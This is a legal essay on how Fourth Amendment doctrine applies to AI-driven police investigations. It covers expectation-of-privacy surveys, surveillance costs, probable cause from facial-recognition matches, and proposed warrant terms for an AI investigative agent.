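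The word "reasonable" could refer to the privacy people do expect, which a survey can measure, or to the privacy they ought to have, which calls for a judgment. Scott-Hayward, Fradella and Eastwood (2025), in *The Role of Empirical Scholarship in Fourth Amendment Privacy Jurisprudence*, observe that courts have traditionally asked what privacy people ought to have. But judges often write as if they were asking what people do expect, as Justice Alito did in *Jones* when he described what people had always expected of the police.

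### Do rulings shape what people expect?

If the test measures actual expectations, it may be circular. Richard Posner wrote in 1979 that whether a person expects privacy "will depend on what the legal rule is". Surveillance could also change what people expect. After ten years of license plate readers, a city's drivers may no longer expect to travel unrecorded, and the government could then argue that the cameras don't invade anyone's privacy.

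The Supreme Court anticipated a simple version of this problem in *Smith*, the case about dialed phone numbers. In a footnote, it imagined the government announcing on national television that police would enter any home without a warrant. People might then expect no privacy at home. The Court thought they should still be protected, and that judges would have to ask what privacy people deserved. The footnote helps less when expectations change slowly and without an announcement.

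For decades, lawyers mostly assumed that people's expectations of privacy follow the law. In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), law professors Kugler and Strahilevitz tested that assumption by surveying Americans before and after *Riley v. California*, the 2014 decision that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. *Riley* was a good case for finding an effect because the ruling was unanimous, surprising and on the front page of most large newspapers.

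A survey firm recruited four separate samples, weighted to resemble the adult population. Participants imagined that police had arrested someone for cocaine possession or attempted murder. They considered eight ways of searching the person's phone, from checking recent calls to reading email, and eight physical searches, such as opening a backpack. For each search, they rated how much the person could expect police not to do it and said whether the Constitution required a warrant.

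| When | Participants | Expected privacy in the phone (1 to 5) | Share of phone searches they thought needed a warrant | Said they had heard of *Riley* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | 700 | 2.79 | 66% | Not asked |
| One week after | 751 | 3.00 | 72% | 40% |
| One year after | 1,399 | 2.74 | 66% | 21% |
| Two years after | 1,294 | 2.78 | 65% | 22% |

Expectations rose slightly in the week after the decision, but only among people who said they had heard of it. A year later, expectations were back to their earlier level. Views on the physical searches did not change significantly. At the end of each later survey, the researchers told participants what the Court had decided and asked again about the phone. Among those who hadn't known, the share of searches they thought needed a warrant rose from 67% to 84%. Kugler and Strahilevitz caution that people may have been repeating what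 the survey had just told them, but the increase fits the idea that rulings have little effect on expectations mainly because few people hear of or remember them.

The study is good evidence against a quick circle, but weaker evidence against a slow one. *Riley* gave people more privacy, so it can't show how they would react to losing some, and two years is a short time for habits to change. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) describes the slow version, in which people get used to one small intrusion after another and become resigned to them. Because legal protection depends on their expectations, the next, larger intrusion is then allowed. Some of the survey's side questions are consistent with this. Between 2014 and 2016, objections to police secretly switching on a suspect's webcam fell from 4.03 to 3.75 on the five-point scale, and objections to facial recognition at the Super Bowl fell from 2.67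 to 2.47. Kugler and Strahilevitz point out that these changes ran against the direction of *Riley*, so the ruling cannot explain them. Getting used to surveillance might explain them, but answers about GPS tracking and fake cell towers hardly changed, which is evidence against that explanation.

Older evidence also suggests that some expectations of privacy persist after courts reject them. In a 1993 survey by Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher, people regarded police examination of bank records as highly intrusive, 17 years after *Miller* had allowed it without a warrant.

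### What surveys can settle

Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that judges should use surveys, partly as a check on precedents the public never accepted. That approach would call *Miller* into question. Surveys might also settle how long police may track someone. *Actual Expectations of Privacy, Fourth Amendment Doctrine, and the Mosaic Theory* (Strahilevitz and Kugler, 2016) examined questions about police using a car's built-in GPS to locate it for an instant, a day, a week or a month. In the *Riley* surveys, answers to these questions averaged between 3.50 and 3.56, somewhat above the midpoint. These averages pool all four periods, so they show that people dislike the tracking in general, but not how much its length matters to them. If people mind a single reading nearly as much as a month of tracking, public opinion is closer to *Chatrie*, which protects even brief phone-location records,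 than to Alito's view in *Jones* that short tracking is acceptable.

Survey results can depend on how the question is worded. When a question about phone-location records described the phone's owner as a robbery suspect, the average answer was about 2.9, just below the midpoint. In the earlier study, people who expected privacy in such records outnumbered those who did not by 1.57 to 1. Kugler and Strahilevitz think that calling someone a suspect makes the search seem more reasonable and so lowers the score. In the invented warehouse case, a survey question could accurately describe the AI investigator as tracking a burglary suspect or as tracking 59 people who had driven past a warehouse, and that choice could decide the result.

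Most people would also have to guess what such an agent can do. Kerr has made this objection about surveillance in general, arguing that some people will guess that intrusions are common and others that they are rare, but "exceedingly few will know the truth". People can answer a survey about house searches by drawing on a shared idea of a home, but a survey about software that combines license plate sightings with card payments would mostly record first impressions.

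### When anyone can rent the tool

Protection can shrink as expectations fall, but also as technology spreads, because the rule in *Kyllo* covers only devices "not in general public use". Anyone with a credit card can rent a capable AI agent, and in the Hacker News experiment an attempt to identify the person behind an account cost only a few dollars. If landlords and jealous former partners can do this, the government will argue that police who do it learn only what any member of the public could. The Court accepted much the same argument about police observation from a plane in *Ciraolo*.

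*Kyllo* may not govern most of what an agent does, but its concern with how widely a technology is used has spread beyond that case. In his *Chatrie* dissent at the Supreme Court, Alito lists "prevalence" among the qualities of a technology that the Court has weighed in Fourth Amendment cases.

The condition also fits badly with *Kyllo*'s stated purpose of preserving the "degree of privacy against government that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted". That level of privacy was fixed in 1791, so it should not fall because a technology becomes widely used.

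A court could limit the damage by separating the software from the data when it applies the public-use condition. The public can rent the model, but it cannot search a police plate-reader database or a phone that police seized in a drug case. In the warehouse investigation, that distinction would protect the drivers' plate sightings and the contacts on the seized phone. It would not protect the pseudonymous seller of power tools, whose posts anyone could read. Data brokers sell phone-location records to private customers, so the distinction would also do little to protect those, even though they are the kind of record that *Chatrie* protects most firmly.

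In *Bond v. United States* (2000), an officer squeezed a bus passenger's bag, and the Court held that this was a search because passengers don't ordinarily expect strangers to squeeze their bags, even though strangers could. By the same reasoning, people who post online expect strangers to read their posts, but not to assemble them into a file with a name and address on it. This argument works only while few people compile such files. If people routinely use AI agents to check dates or tenants, the argument will start to support the police.

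### What an hour of surveillance costs

Courts have also based expectations of privacy on what surveillance police could afford. In *Jones*, Alito wrote that tracking someone for weeks had once been too expensive to be common, and *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* repeated the point.

None of these opinions gave figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated costs in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They put an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour, including benefits. Following a driver without being noticed takes about five cars with an agent in each, one car for each direction the driver might turn and one to move ahead. A beeper cuts this to one car and two agents. A GPS tracker takes two agents an hour to install and another hour to remove, plus a $40 monthly service fee. The phone figures below come from what three carriers charged police in 2009.

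| Method | Cost per hour, over one day | Cost per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car with a beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone tracking by the carrier | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

From these figures, Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. The five cars cost less than three times as much as the beeper, so by this rule *Knotts* was right to allow the beeper on public roads. The cars cost about 770 times as much as the GPS tracker, and the beeper nearly 300 times as much, so the justices in *Jones* were right to object. Bankston and Soltani admit that the tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but think it has the advantage of resting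 on facts that a court can check.

If tracking counts as a search when it is ten times cheaper than the older method, the answer can depend on how long the tracking lasts, because nearly all the cost of a GPS tracker comes at the start. For two hours of tracking, the device costs $240 and the five cars cost $550, so there would be no search. By my arithmetic, the device becomes ten times cheaper than the cars after about nine hours, and ten times cheaper than the beeper after about 21. With phone tracking, the answer can also depend on the carrier. At 2009 prices, two hours would have cost $30 for a Sprint customer and $125 for an AT&T customer, so compared with the five cars, only tracking the Sprint customer would be a search.

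The cost argument also fits *Chatrie* poorly. A police department could easily spend $550 to follow one suspect for two hours, but it could not, at any price, go back and follow 19 people who had been near a robbery three weeks earlier. An hourly rate doesn't capture this reach into the past, which the majority stressed.

If the warehouse agent spent $4 on each driver's month of movements, tracking all 60 drivers would cost $240, the same as one GPS tracker. The $4 figure is the top price in the Hacker News experiment, which involved a different task. Following all 60 with five-car teams for 28 days would cost about $11 million. This comparison favors the agent, because a team sees everything a driver does, while plate cameras may catch a car only a couple of times a day. But even after a large correction, the agent would be far past the tenfold line, and adding a driver or a month would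 cost almost nothing. In a 2007 GPS case, Posner, by then a judge, described the logical extreme of such tracking as an alternative to "hiring another 10 million police officers" to tail every vehicle.

However, nearly all software fails this test, so it does little to separate searches that need a warrant from those that don't. A computer search of arrest records surely costs less than a tenth as much as sending a clerk through paper files, and nobody thinks it needs a warrant. Bankston and Soltani limited their proposal to location tracking, though they hoped it might extend to other techniques. In *Knotts*, the Court had already refused to treat police efficiency as unconstitutional. Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome ordinary gains in efficiency and object only to radical ones.

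Their estimates also leave out the time it takes to read the results. That omission mattered little in 2014, when someone still had to go through the data a tracker produced. Reading stayed expensive after collection became cheap, but an AI investigator takes over the reading. The savings reported so far would not always trigger the rule. For example, Longeye's saving for the Oklahoma City detective who listened to jail calls was roughly fourfold.

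### Restoring the old balance

The cost argument draws on a broader theory, Kerr's 2011 account of "equilibrium-adjustment," in which courts respond to new technology by trying to restore the earlier balance of power between police and suspects. Judges tighten the rules when a tool makes it much easier for police to gather evidence, and loosen them when technology makes crimes easier to hide. Bankston and Soltani accept the theory as both a description of what courts do and a good policy, but they disagree with Kerr about the third-party doctrine, which he defends with an early version of the theory.

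The theory needs a starting date for comparison. In *Kyllo*, the Court used the adoption of the Fourth Amendment, but Kerr says that judges can use any date before the technology arrived. Bankston and Soltani compare a GPS tracker with the beeper it replaced. Comparing each tool only with its predecessor can miss gradual progress. Three successive tools, each five times cheaper than the last, would make surveillance 125 times cheaper without any of them crossing the tenfold line. AI tools improve in about this way, with a new version every few months.

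Some of what an agent infers does have a baseline. One officer following the clinic patient on foot for a week could have learned of his treatment, at a cost of $8,400 on Bankston and Soltani's figures. A police force would have spent that much only on someone it already suspected of something serious, so a court restoring the old balance would require comparable grounds before letting the agent infer the treatment.

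A model trained on the records of a million other people might predict an illness from small changes in a driver's routine. No number of officers could have done that, so there is no earlier level of police effort to compare it with. A court could say that police power to draw such inferences used to be zero and should stay there, but that would also forbid inferences few people would object to, such as one that locates a kidnapped child. Or it could ignore the method and ask how police used to learn that a stranger was ill. They generally had to ask him, his family or his doctor, each of whom could refuse. This comparison seems more useful to me because it gives the court something to preserve. It requires the judge to make a value judgment, that illness is the kind of fact people should be able to keep from the police, rather than measure the old balance between police power and privacy.

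Criminals can use AI agents too, and if that makes fraud harder to trace, Kerr's theory gives the government a reason to ask for looser rules. A court would then have to estimate whether AI had helped police or criminals more. Paul Ohm, a law professor who broadly supports the theory, questioned how well it works when a technology helps both. He suggested that solving a crime should take about as long, on average, as it did in the past. That can be measured, but the standard would penalize police for solving burglaries faster even if they invaded nobody's privacy.

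### Gorsuch's attack and the majority's reply

Justice Gorsuch would abandon the test. Concurring only in the judgment in *Chatrie*, he objected that it has no basis in the Amendment's text or history, and that he would not know how to apply it even if it did. It might ask what privacy people actually expect, or what they should expect. "In truth, nobody knows", he wrote, and he thought the Court was the wrong body to answer either question. In his view, judges have no good way to find out what most Americans think, and no authority to substitute their own values for those in the Constitution and laws.

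He doubted that most Americans accept the third-party doctrine's premise that they can expect no privacy in records held by their banks, pharmacists or doctors. He also asked why two hours of digital tracking should count as a search when an officer could freely follow the same man for two hours. He thought the Court was now judging privacy as it had once judged obscenity, with judges claiming to know it when they saw it.

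The majority answered mainly in its fifth footnote. Justice Kagan wrote that the Court had applied *Katz* faithfully for some 60 years and had reaffirmed it in *Carpenter* after considering the same arguments. In *Kyllo* and *Jones*, the Court had also refused to make trespass the only measure of a violation. She did not think *Katz* was undermined when property and privacy lead to the same result, because property law naturally influences what people regard as private. Gorsuch, who would start from property instead, took the overlap as a sign that the majority was already relying on property.

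The footnote is a fair defense of keeping the test, but it doesn't say which of Gorsuch's two questions the test is meant to answer. The main opinion comes closer. It offers "guideposts" instead of fixed rules: protecting the privacies of life from arbitrary power, and placing obstacles in the way of "a too permeating police surveillance". Those are judgments about how much power the government should have. Yet the opinion also treats society's expectations as if they were facts. It cites a Pew survey showing that 91% of Americans own smartphones, but no survey of what they expect police to do with the data.

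In cases about AI investigators, the guideposts are the stronger half of the opinion. A judge who asks whether a system allows police to watch everyone doesn't have to wait for the public to form a view of the system or lower the standard as people grow resigned to surveillance. But the answer depends heavily on the judge.

### Can anyone predict the answer?

In most everyday cases the test is predictable. Police know that they need a warrant to search a house but not to watch a street. The test is less predictable for new surveillance tools, which lower courts have been dealing with in the eight years since *Carpenter*. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a Texas Law Review survey of their decisions, finds a wide array of challenges to digital surveillance. It interprets *Carpenter* as splitting the test into two questions. A court first asks whether this type of information, once combined,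 could violate a reasonable expectation of privacy, and then whether the information in the actual case did.

The plate-reader rulings of autumn 2026 show how much the outcome depends on which question a judge emphasizes. Judge Hill considered a month of sightings and the reach of the whole network, while Judge Lewis considered a snapshot of one car, and they reached opposite results. *Chatrie* makes Judge Lewis's question matter less but leaves courts to decide which databases are protected. Alito's dissent lists nine qualities of a technology that the Court has considered, including cost, accuracy and conspicuousness, but the case law does not rank them.

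The majority rejected the government's proposed time limit partly because it would "keep defendants and judges guessing for years to come". A police department setting up an AI investigator has to make similar guesses about everything except phone-location data. An officer who is unsure about one query can ask a prosecutor, but the department has to write its guess into the software, which will repeat it in every investigation until a court rules.

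## Can an AI's conclusion justify a warrant, and can a warrant limit an AI?

If an AI investigator's queries are searches, a court still has to decide whether they were reasonable, which usually depends on whether police had a valid warrant. A detective might cite an AI's conclusion to a magistrate to justify a warrant, or ask for a warrant for the AI to carry out. Judges have begun to rule on machine conclusions, mostly in cases about facial recognition. They have said very little about warrants for software that chooses its own steps.

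### How judges treat tips and dogs

Police have long relied on sources they cannot fully check. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police in a Chicago suburb received an anonymous letter accusing a married couple of dealing drugs. It predicted that the wife would drive to Florida and that the husband would fly down and drive the car back full of drugs. Police confirmed most of the travel plan, and the Supreme Court upheld the warrant they then obtained. The Court told judges to weigh all the circumstances together, including how the source knew, how reliable the source was and how much police had confirmed.

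In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a Miami bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found a young man who fit the description and had a gun. The Court still excluded the gun because the caller had given no sign of how he knew about it. A tip must be "reliable in its assertion of illegality", not just accurate in describing a person. In the invented warehouse case, the agent may be right about where the clinic patient drives each morning, but that is not evidence that he broke into a warehouse.

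The closest precedent for a machine's conclusion is probably *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a case about a drug-detection dog. An officer stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired license plate and saw that Harris was very nervous and had an open can of beer. The officer's dog, Aldo, alerted at the door handle. The officer found none of the drugs Aldo could detect, but did find ingredients for methamphetamine. Weeks later, the officer stopped Harris again, and Aldo alerted again, but the officer found nothing.

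Florida's highest court had required the state to produce the dog's record in the field, including false alerts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. Justice Kagan wrote that field records are misleading, because nobody finds out about the drugs a dog misses, and an apparent false alert may be caused by a lingering smell. Controlled tests are better evidence. If a genuine organization has certified a dog after such tests, a court may presume that its alert gives probable cause, but the defendant can challenge that presumption by questioning the handler or calling an expert.

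The government could ask for the same presumption for software. That would be reasonable for a tool that does one task, such as matching license plates, because a laboratory can measure how often it errs. But an AI investigator does a different task in every case. A department could test one by running it on solved burglaries and counting how often it ranked the real culprit first, but solved cases are probably easier than unsolved ones, and the culprit is more likely to appear in the data.

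*Harris* also doesn't address how many people are screened, which matters much more for software than for dogs. Aldo sniffed one truck, whose driver had already given the officer some reason for concern. An AI tool may examine everyone in a database, so the same error rate produces far more mistakes.

### The Kentucky ruling

In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, had jailed on check fraud charges. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Osorio accuses Detective Ryan Kilmer of relying solely on a facial-recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check.

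Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer has denied wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had shown no such violation.

Kilmer had a warrant, which usually helps an officer. But the judge saw good reason to think that no one would have issued it if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio. A magistrate can't ask how reliable the software is without being told that a name came from it.

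The ruling comes from one trial judge at an early stage of the case, when courts generally assume the plaintiff's account is true. It doesn't forbid police from using AI to find suspects or from citing a match alongside other evidence, but it leaves open how much corroboration is enough and what kind counts.

### What a match is worth

Suppose one driver among a million committed a burglary, and a tool compares all of them with the evidence. It flags the culprit 90% of the time and flags one in 10,000 innocent drivers. A vendor could truthfully say that the tool clears 99.99% of innocent people.

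The tool will flag about 100 innocent drivers. The chance that any one flagged driver is the culprit is 0.9 divided by 100.9, or slightly under 1%.

Suppose police learn, without using the tool, that the culprit must be one of 200 people who knew the warehouse's alarm code. Among the 199 innocent people, the tool will flag 0.02 people on average. The chance that a flagged person is the culprit is then 0.9 divided by 0.92, or about 98%. The tool's accuracy hasn't changed, but police are now using it on people they already had reason to suspect.

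The calculation assumes that there is exactly one culprit, that he is in the group, and that police had no reason to suspect any member more than another before using the tool. It also assumes that the tool's error rates hold for these people, which means whatever put them in the group doesn't also make the tool more likely to flag them.

Uncertainty about whether the culprit is in the group matters little. If there is only an even chance that he is among the 200, a person the tool flags is still about 96% likely to be the culprit. But suppose that police chose the 200 because they look like a man on a security video, and then ran a facial-recognition tool that wrongly flags one in ten people who look that similar. The tool would flag about 20 innocent people, and a person it flagged would have only about a 4% chance of being the culprit.

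| Who the tool checks | Innocent people flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged person is the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 drivers | 100 | 0.9% |
| 200 people with the alarm code, including the culprit | 0.02 | 98% |
| The same 200, with an even chance that the culprit is among them | 0.02 | 96% |
| 200 people who look like the culprit, including him | 20 | 4% |

The order of the steps doesn't affect the result. If police run the tool first and then learn about the alarm code, the same arithmetic applies to the flagged drivers who knew the code. So starting with an AI's answer and working backward, which Andrew Guthrie Ferguson warns against, can be rational if the later evidence is independent of whatever produced the answer.

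The Supreme Court said in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) that probable cause cannot be reduced to a percentage. It requires less than proof that someone is more likely guilty than not. But a 1% chance is well below any plausible reading of a "fair probability", so *Osorio* reaches the right result for a match from a large database, even if the software is very good.

### When the corroboration is not independent

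Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit against a Detroit police officer shows how easily corroboration can repeat a machine's mistake. In January 2023, a man reported that an armed robber had taken his car and that a woman he had spent time with that day seemed to be involved. Police ran a facial-recognition search using gas station video of the woman. According to *Woodruff v. Oliver* (E.D. Mich. 2025), the search produced 73 candidates, which an investigator narrowed to Woodruff. Two colleagues reviewed his choice.

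Detectives then put an eight-year-old mug shot of Woodruff in a photo lineup, and the victim picked her. He said he had spent hours with the woman. But the software had selected Woodruff because she resembled the woman in the video. The victim could easily see the same resemblance, so the lineup was likely to repeat the software's mistake, as in the last row of the table.

The police also had better evidence that pointed to someone else. The victim had given the woman's name as Trinidad. A man police caught driving the stolen car looked at her picture, also called her Trinidad, and said she was his Facebook friend. Two days later, the officer, LaShauntia Oliver, requested a warrant for Woodruff anyway.

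When police brought Woodruff in, Oliver saw at once that they had the wrong person, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not. Oliver told her superior and a magistrate, but Woodruff stayed in custody until that evening, and prosecutors did not drop the case for almost three weeks.

Judge Judith Levy ruled for Oliver in August 2025. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that she found Oliver was not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out. Woodruff's lawyer said he would appeal.

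The difference from *Osorio* is partly procedural, since Levy had the evidence and Meredith had only the pleadings. But the lineup probably also mattered. A victim's identification has long counted heavily toward probable cause, and courts have had little reason to ask whether a machine chose the person because she resembled the suspect. Unless courts start asking this, police can satisfy *Osorio* with a photo lineup that adds very little evidence.

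Officers can also misunderstand what the software reports. Police arrested Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, in 2024 after a database search returned him as a 93% match for a man who had tried to lure a child in a restaurant 300 miles away, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026). A figure like this is usually the software's measure of how similar two images are, not the chance that they show the same person. In a large enough database, several people may score above 90%. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer treated a list of possible matches as a near-certain identification and left evidence in Dillon's favor out of his warrant application.

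Many departments already tell officers that a match is only a lead. Osorio's complaint says that Florence's policy did. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes a complaint over another arrest, which says that the officer admitted under oath that a match required corroboration and that he had none. These are plaintiffs' accounts, and cases in which officers followed the policy rarely reach court. Still, the two complaints suggest that a written warning does little once an officer has a name. An AI investigator's explanation is likely to be more persuasive than a face match, because it gives reasons that sound like a detective's.

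### The agent's list of eight

The warehouse agent gave the detective eight names. If one person committed all five burglaries and is on the list, the average chance for each name is one in eight. The agent's scores may distinguish between the eight, but nobody knows whether a score of 80 means anything close to an 80% chance of guilt.

Resch, in *Digital Parallel Construction*, a column for defense lawyers, suggests that courts treat an algorithm's output like an informant's tip. They would ask what the output was based on, how reliable the system is, and whether police found independent support or only confirmed what was already in the output. The approach is sensible because judges already know how to apply it, and it distinguishes quite well among the names on the list.

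The clinic patient is there because he passed two of the warehouses and the agent thought he might need money. Checking that he really does attend the clinic would confirm the agent's facts without adding any evidence of burglary. A warrant to search his home on this basis should fail under *J.L.*

The driver whom the agent linked to an account selling used power tools is different, because police can check the claim. The warehouses may have serial numbers for the stolen tools. If an officer buys a drill from the account and its number matches, police have strong evidence that the account sold a stolen tool, and that evidence doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. They would still need to show that the driver runs the account, since the agent could be wrong about that.

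### What a warrant has to settle in advance

The agent's own queries may also need a warrant. The Supreme Court explained in *Chatrie* that probable cause for a search concerns where the evidence is, so police don't need to suspect the person whose records they search. A magistrate can therefore approve a database search before police have a suspect, which makes the particularity requirement the main limit on the search's scope.

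Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, thought the warrant in *Chatrie* failed at its second and third steps, where officers chose whose data to examine further. The promise to "attempt" to narrow the list did not require them to, and the warrant gave no criteria. Officers could therefore get increasingly sensitive information without persuading a magistrate that they had probable cause to look at those particular people.

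Jackson pointed out that the officers had initially asked for the further data and account details of all 19 users, and cut the list only because Google insisted. Nothing in the warrant would have stopped the police from going ahead with all 19, so it was Google's employees who protected the ten people left off the list.

The same objection applies more strongly to an AI investigator. The officers in *Chatrie* narrowed the users twice, from 19 to nine and then to three. In the warehouse case, the agent decided which vehicles to follow for a month, which phones to trace home, which old evidence file to open and which drivers to drop. No judge gave it criteria for these choices, and it mostly used data the department already held, so there was no outside company like Google to object. The detective could not have explained the choices to a court because she did not make them.

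The government's best reply is that officers normally decide how to carry out a warrant. In *Dalia v. United States* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge who authorized officers to bug an office did not also have to authorize them to break in to install the device. But the judge in *Dalia* had approved the office. When an AI agent moves from plate sightings to a seized phone, it is choosing a new place to search, and the Fourth Amendment assigns that choice to the magistrate.

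Software could have less discretion than officers. If a warrant says to report any vehicle that passed at least three warehouses, software can apply that rule identically to every driver. Jackson objected to the absence of criteria and a judge's approval, and a warrant with a fixed rule would supply both. That advantage disappears if the warrant says to look for suspicious movements, because the software then has to decide what is suspicious.

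More accurate software doesn't solve this problem either. Security Boulevard's *Geofence Warrants and Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes a warrant's accuracy (whether it correctly identifies what police want) from its specificity (whether it is narrow enough to leave out everything else). It asks whether a warrant for all evidence of drug dealing by anyone in a dataset would be specific enough if AI could find that evidence reliably. Such a warrant should not count as specific enough, because it would let police investigate everyone in the dataset and learn only afterward whom they had reason to suspect.

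### A warrant for the warehouse case

The detective told the agent only to find out who committed the burglaries. A magistrate could not approve that instruction as a warrant because it states only a goal. A narrower warrant might contain these terms.

| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Sources | The agent may query the county's plate-reader database, the purchased location file, and public listings that offer the stolen models of tools. It may not open seized phones or other case files. |
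| Time and place | It may retrieve only records from within 500 meters of each warehouse, from an hour before each break-in to an hour after. |
| Filter | It may report a vehicle or phone only if the records place it near at least three of the five warehouses. |
| Permitted inferences | It may conclude that a vehicle and a phone traveled together. It may not look up what kind of place a person visits, or draw conclusions about health, religion, politics, relationships or money. |
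| Stopping points | It must stop when it has a list without names. The detective must give a judge her reasons for each entry before the agent retrieves a name, links an online account to a person, or looks at movements outside the five periods. |
| Logs | The system must record every query, the number of results, and every theory the agent tried and dropped. The department must file a sealed copy with the court within ten days. |
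| Deletion | The department must delete its copies of records about everyone the judge has not approved within 30 days. The court keeps the sealed copy until the case ends. |

The agent could not have discovered the clinic visits under this warrant, because it would not have retrieved a month of anyone's movements. It also could not have searched the phone from the drug case.

Probable cause is stronger for the plate readers than for the phones, because anyone stealing power tools in quantity probably needs a vehicle. The robber in *Chatrie* seemed to be talking on a phone, but nothing shows that this burglar carried one. The detective could argue that nearly everyone carries one, and the magistrate would have to decide whether that is enough when the burglar had a good reason to leave a phone at home.

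A threshold of three warehouses protects most innocent drivers, but it would miss a burglar whose car the cameras recorded at only two. The detective could ask the judge to lower the threshold, but she would have to say how many more people that would expose.

The limit on inferences is the hardest to justify and enforce. Because the Supreme Court doesn't treat an inference as a search, a magistrate may have no power to forbid one. A department also can't easily tell what a language model has concluded if the model never writes the conclusion down. Forbidding the query that supports the inference is more practical. The agent must usually look up an address to learn that it belongs to a clinic, and the lookup would appear in the log.

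Deleting the data conflicts with the rights of a future defendant, who may want to show that twenty other drivers fit the same pattern. That requires keeping their records. The sealed copy is a compromise that keeps the data from the police but preserves it for the defense.

### Delay and steps nobody can foresee

Police would object to the delay of returning to a judge, but it need not be long. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court noted that judges in one area had approved emailed warrant requests in under 15 minutes. The warehouse burglaries took place over six weeks, so waiting a day would have done little harm. When someone's life is in danger, police can rely on the emergency exception and go to a judge afterward.

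A stronger version of this objection is that frequent requests would make judges careless. A magistrate may read a single application closely but just sign a list of 60 vehicles with a paragraph of fluent reasons for each. The draft therefore has few stopping points and puts them where the intrusion increases, when the agent moves from unnamed records to names and from the crime scenes to the rest of a person's life.

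The other objection is that nobody can list the steps of an investigation in advance. A detective may find an unexpected receipt in a suspect's car and follow it to the shop. The Court dealt with a similar objection in *Karo* by saying that a warrant could describe the tracking instead of the destination. Similarly, a warrant for an agent could describe the kinds of steps allowed and require a new application for any other kind. This would sometimes interrupt the agent at a promising point, as happens to detectives when a lead takes them to someone's home, which they usually need a warrant to enter.

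It is less clear whether magistrates may write such detailed terms. Orin Kerr has argued that they lack the authority to dictate how police search a computer, and that courts should judge the method afterward. The Vermont Supreme Court took a different position in 2012, when it upheld most of the conditions a judge had attached to a computer warrant. It struck down one that would have barred police from using evidence of other crimes they found in plain view. The plain-view exception is a serious problem with AI investigators, because an agent reads everything it can access. If it found evidence of a different crime in records it had permission to read, the department could argue that the evidence was in plain view.

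Review after the fact works reasonably well for ordinary computer searches, because the defendant usually knows that police took the computer. An AI agent's search doesn't remove the computer, so the person searched may not know about it, and a judge who sets no terms beforehand may never hear about the search again.

### Why an illegal search may have no consequence

Even if a warrant is defective, courts will often admit the evidence under the good-faith exception. A judge would probably not call an officer unreasonable for relying on the first AI warrant of its kind, since no court would have explained what such a warrant must contain. The trial court in *Chatrie* admitted the location data on similar reasoning. Such cases may clarify the law, but their defendants usually gain nothing.

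In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court also excused an error in a police database. Officers arrested Bennie Herring because a neighboring county's computer wrongly listed an active warrant for him, and they found drugs and a gun. The Court admitted both because it considered the mistake isolated negligence, but it said that reckless or routine errors could be different. To have evidence excluded, a defendant whom an AI investigator wrongly singled out would therefore need to show that the department knew or should have known how often the software was wrong. If *Herring* applies, a department that never measures the error rate may be in a better position than one that does, unless courts treat using untested software as reckless.

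Exclusion also doesn't help someone like Osorio, who had no incriminating evidence to exclude. He has to sue for damages, and qualified immunity often defeats such suits. A ruling by one trial judge in Kentucky generally doesn't make the law clearly established for officers elsewhere. Some people do recover money, as when Detroit paid $300,000 to another man whom police arrested because of facial recognition. Others bear the loss themselves. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a father who lost $45,000.

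All of these remedies require the person to know that police used AI. Resch describes how that use can disappear from the record. An officer runs video of a car with an unreadable license plate through an enhancement program, which produces a readable one. The officer looks up the owner, finds other evidence and writes that he identified the car from the footage. But the program may have invented the number. In *State v. Puloka*, a Washington murder case, the judge refused to admit video that the defense had enhanced with AI, after an expert testified that the software had added about sixteen times as many pixels and created false detail.

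Software that drafts police reports can make this harder to detect. In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police that they would not accept reports written with AI help. One of their concerns was that a popular product kept no copy of its draft, so nobody could later show which words were the officer's.

A defendant who does find out can use *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). The defendant must first make a substantial showing that the officer's sworn statement contained a deliberate or reckless falsehood, and then prove it at a hearing. The judge removes the falsehood and decides whether the rest still establishes probable cause. Many courts also apply this test to facts the officer left out, by adding them to the statement.

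An Ohio murder case is testing how warrant law applies to AI. After a man was killed on a Cleveland street in February 2024, police had another agency run store video through Clearview AI, a facial-recognition service, which returned several possible matches, including Qeyeon Tolbert. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* reports that police got a warrant for his home without disclosing the tool and found a gun they said was the murder weapon. The trial judge excluded the evidence. Judge Calabrese (2025), in *2025 Ohio 4469*, wrote for the appeals court that the trial judge had not ruled on whether the sworn statement supporting the warrant was false or misleading.

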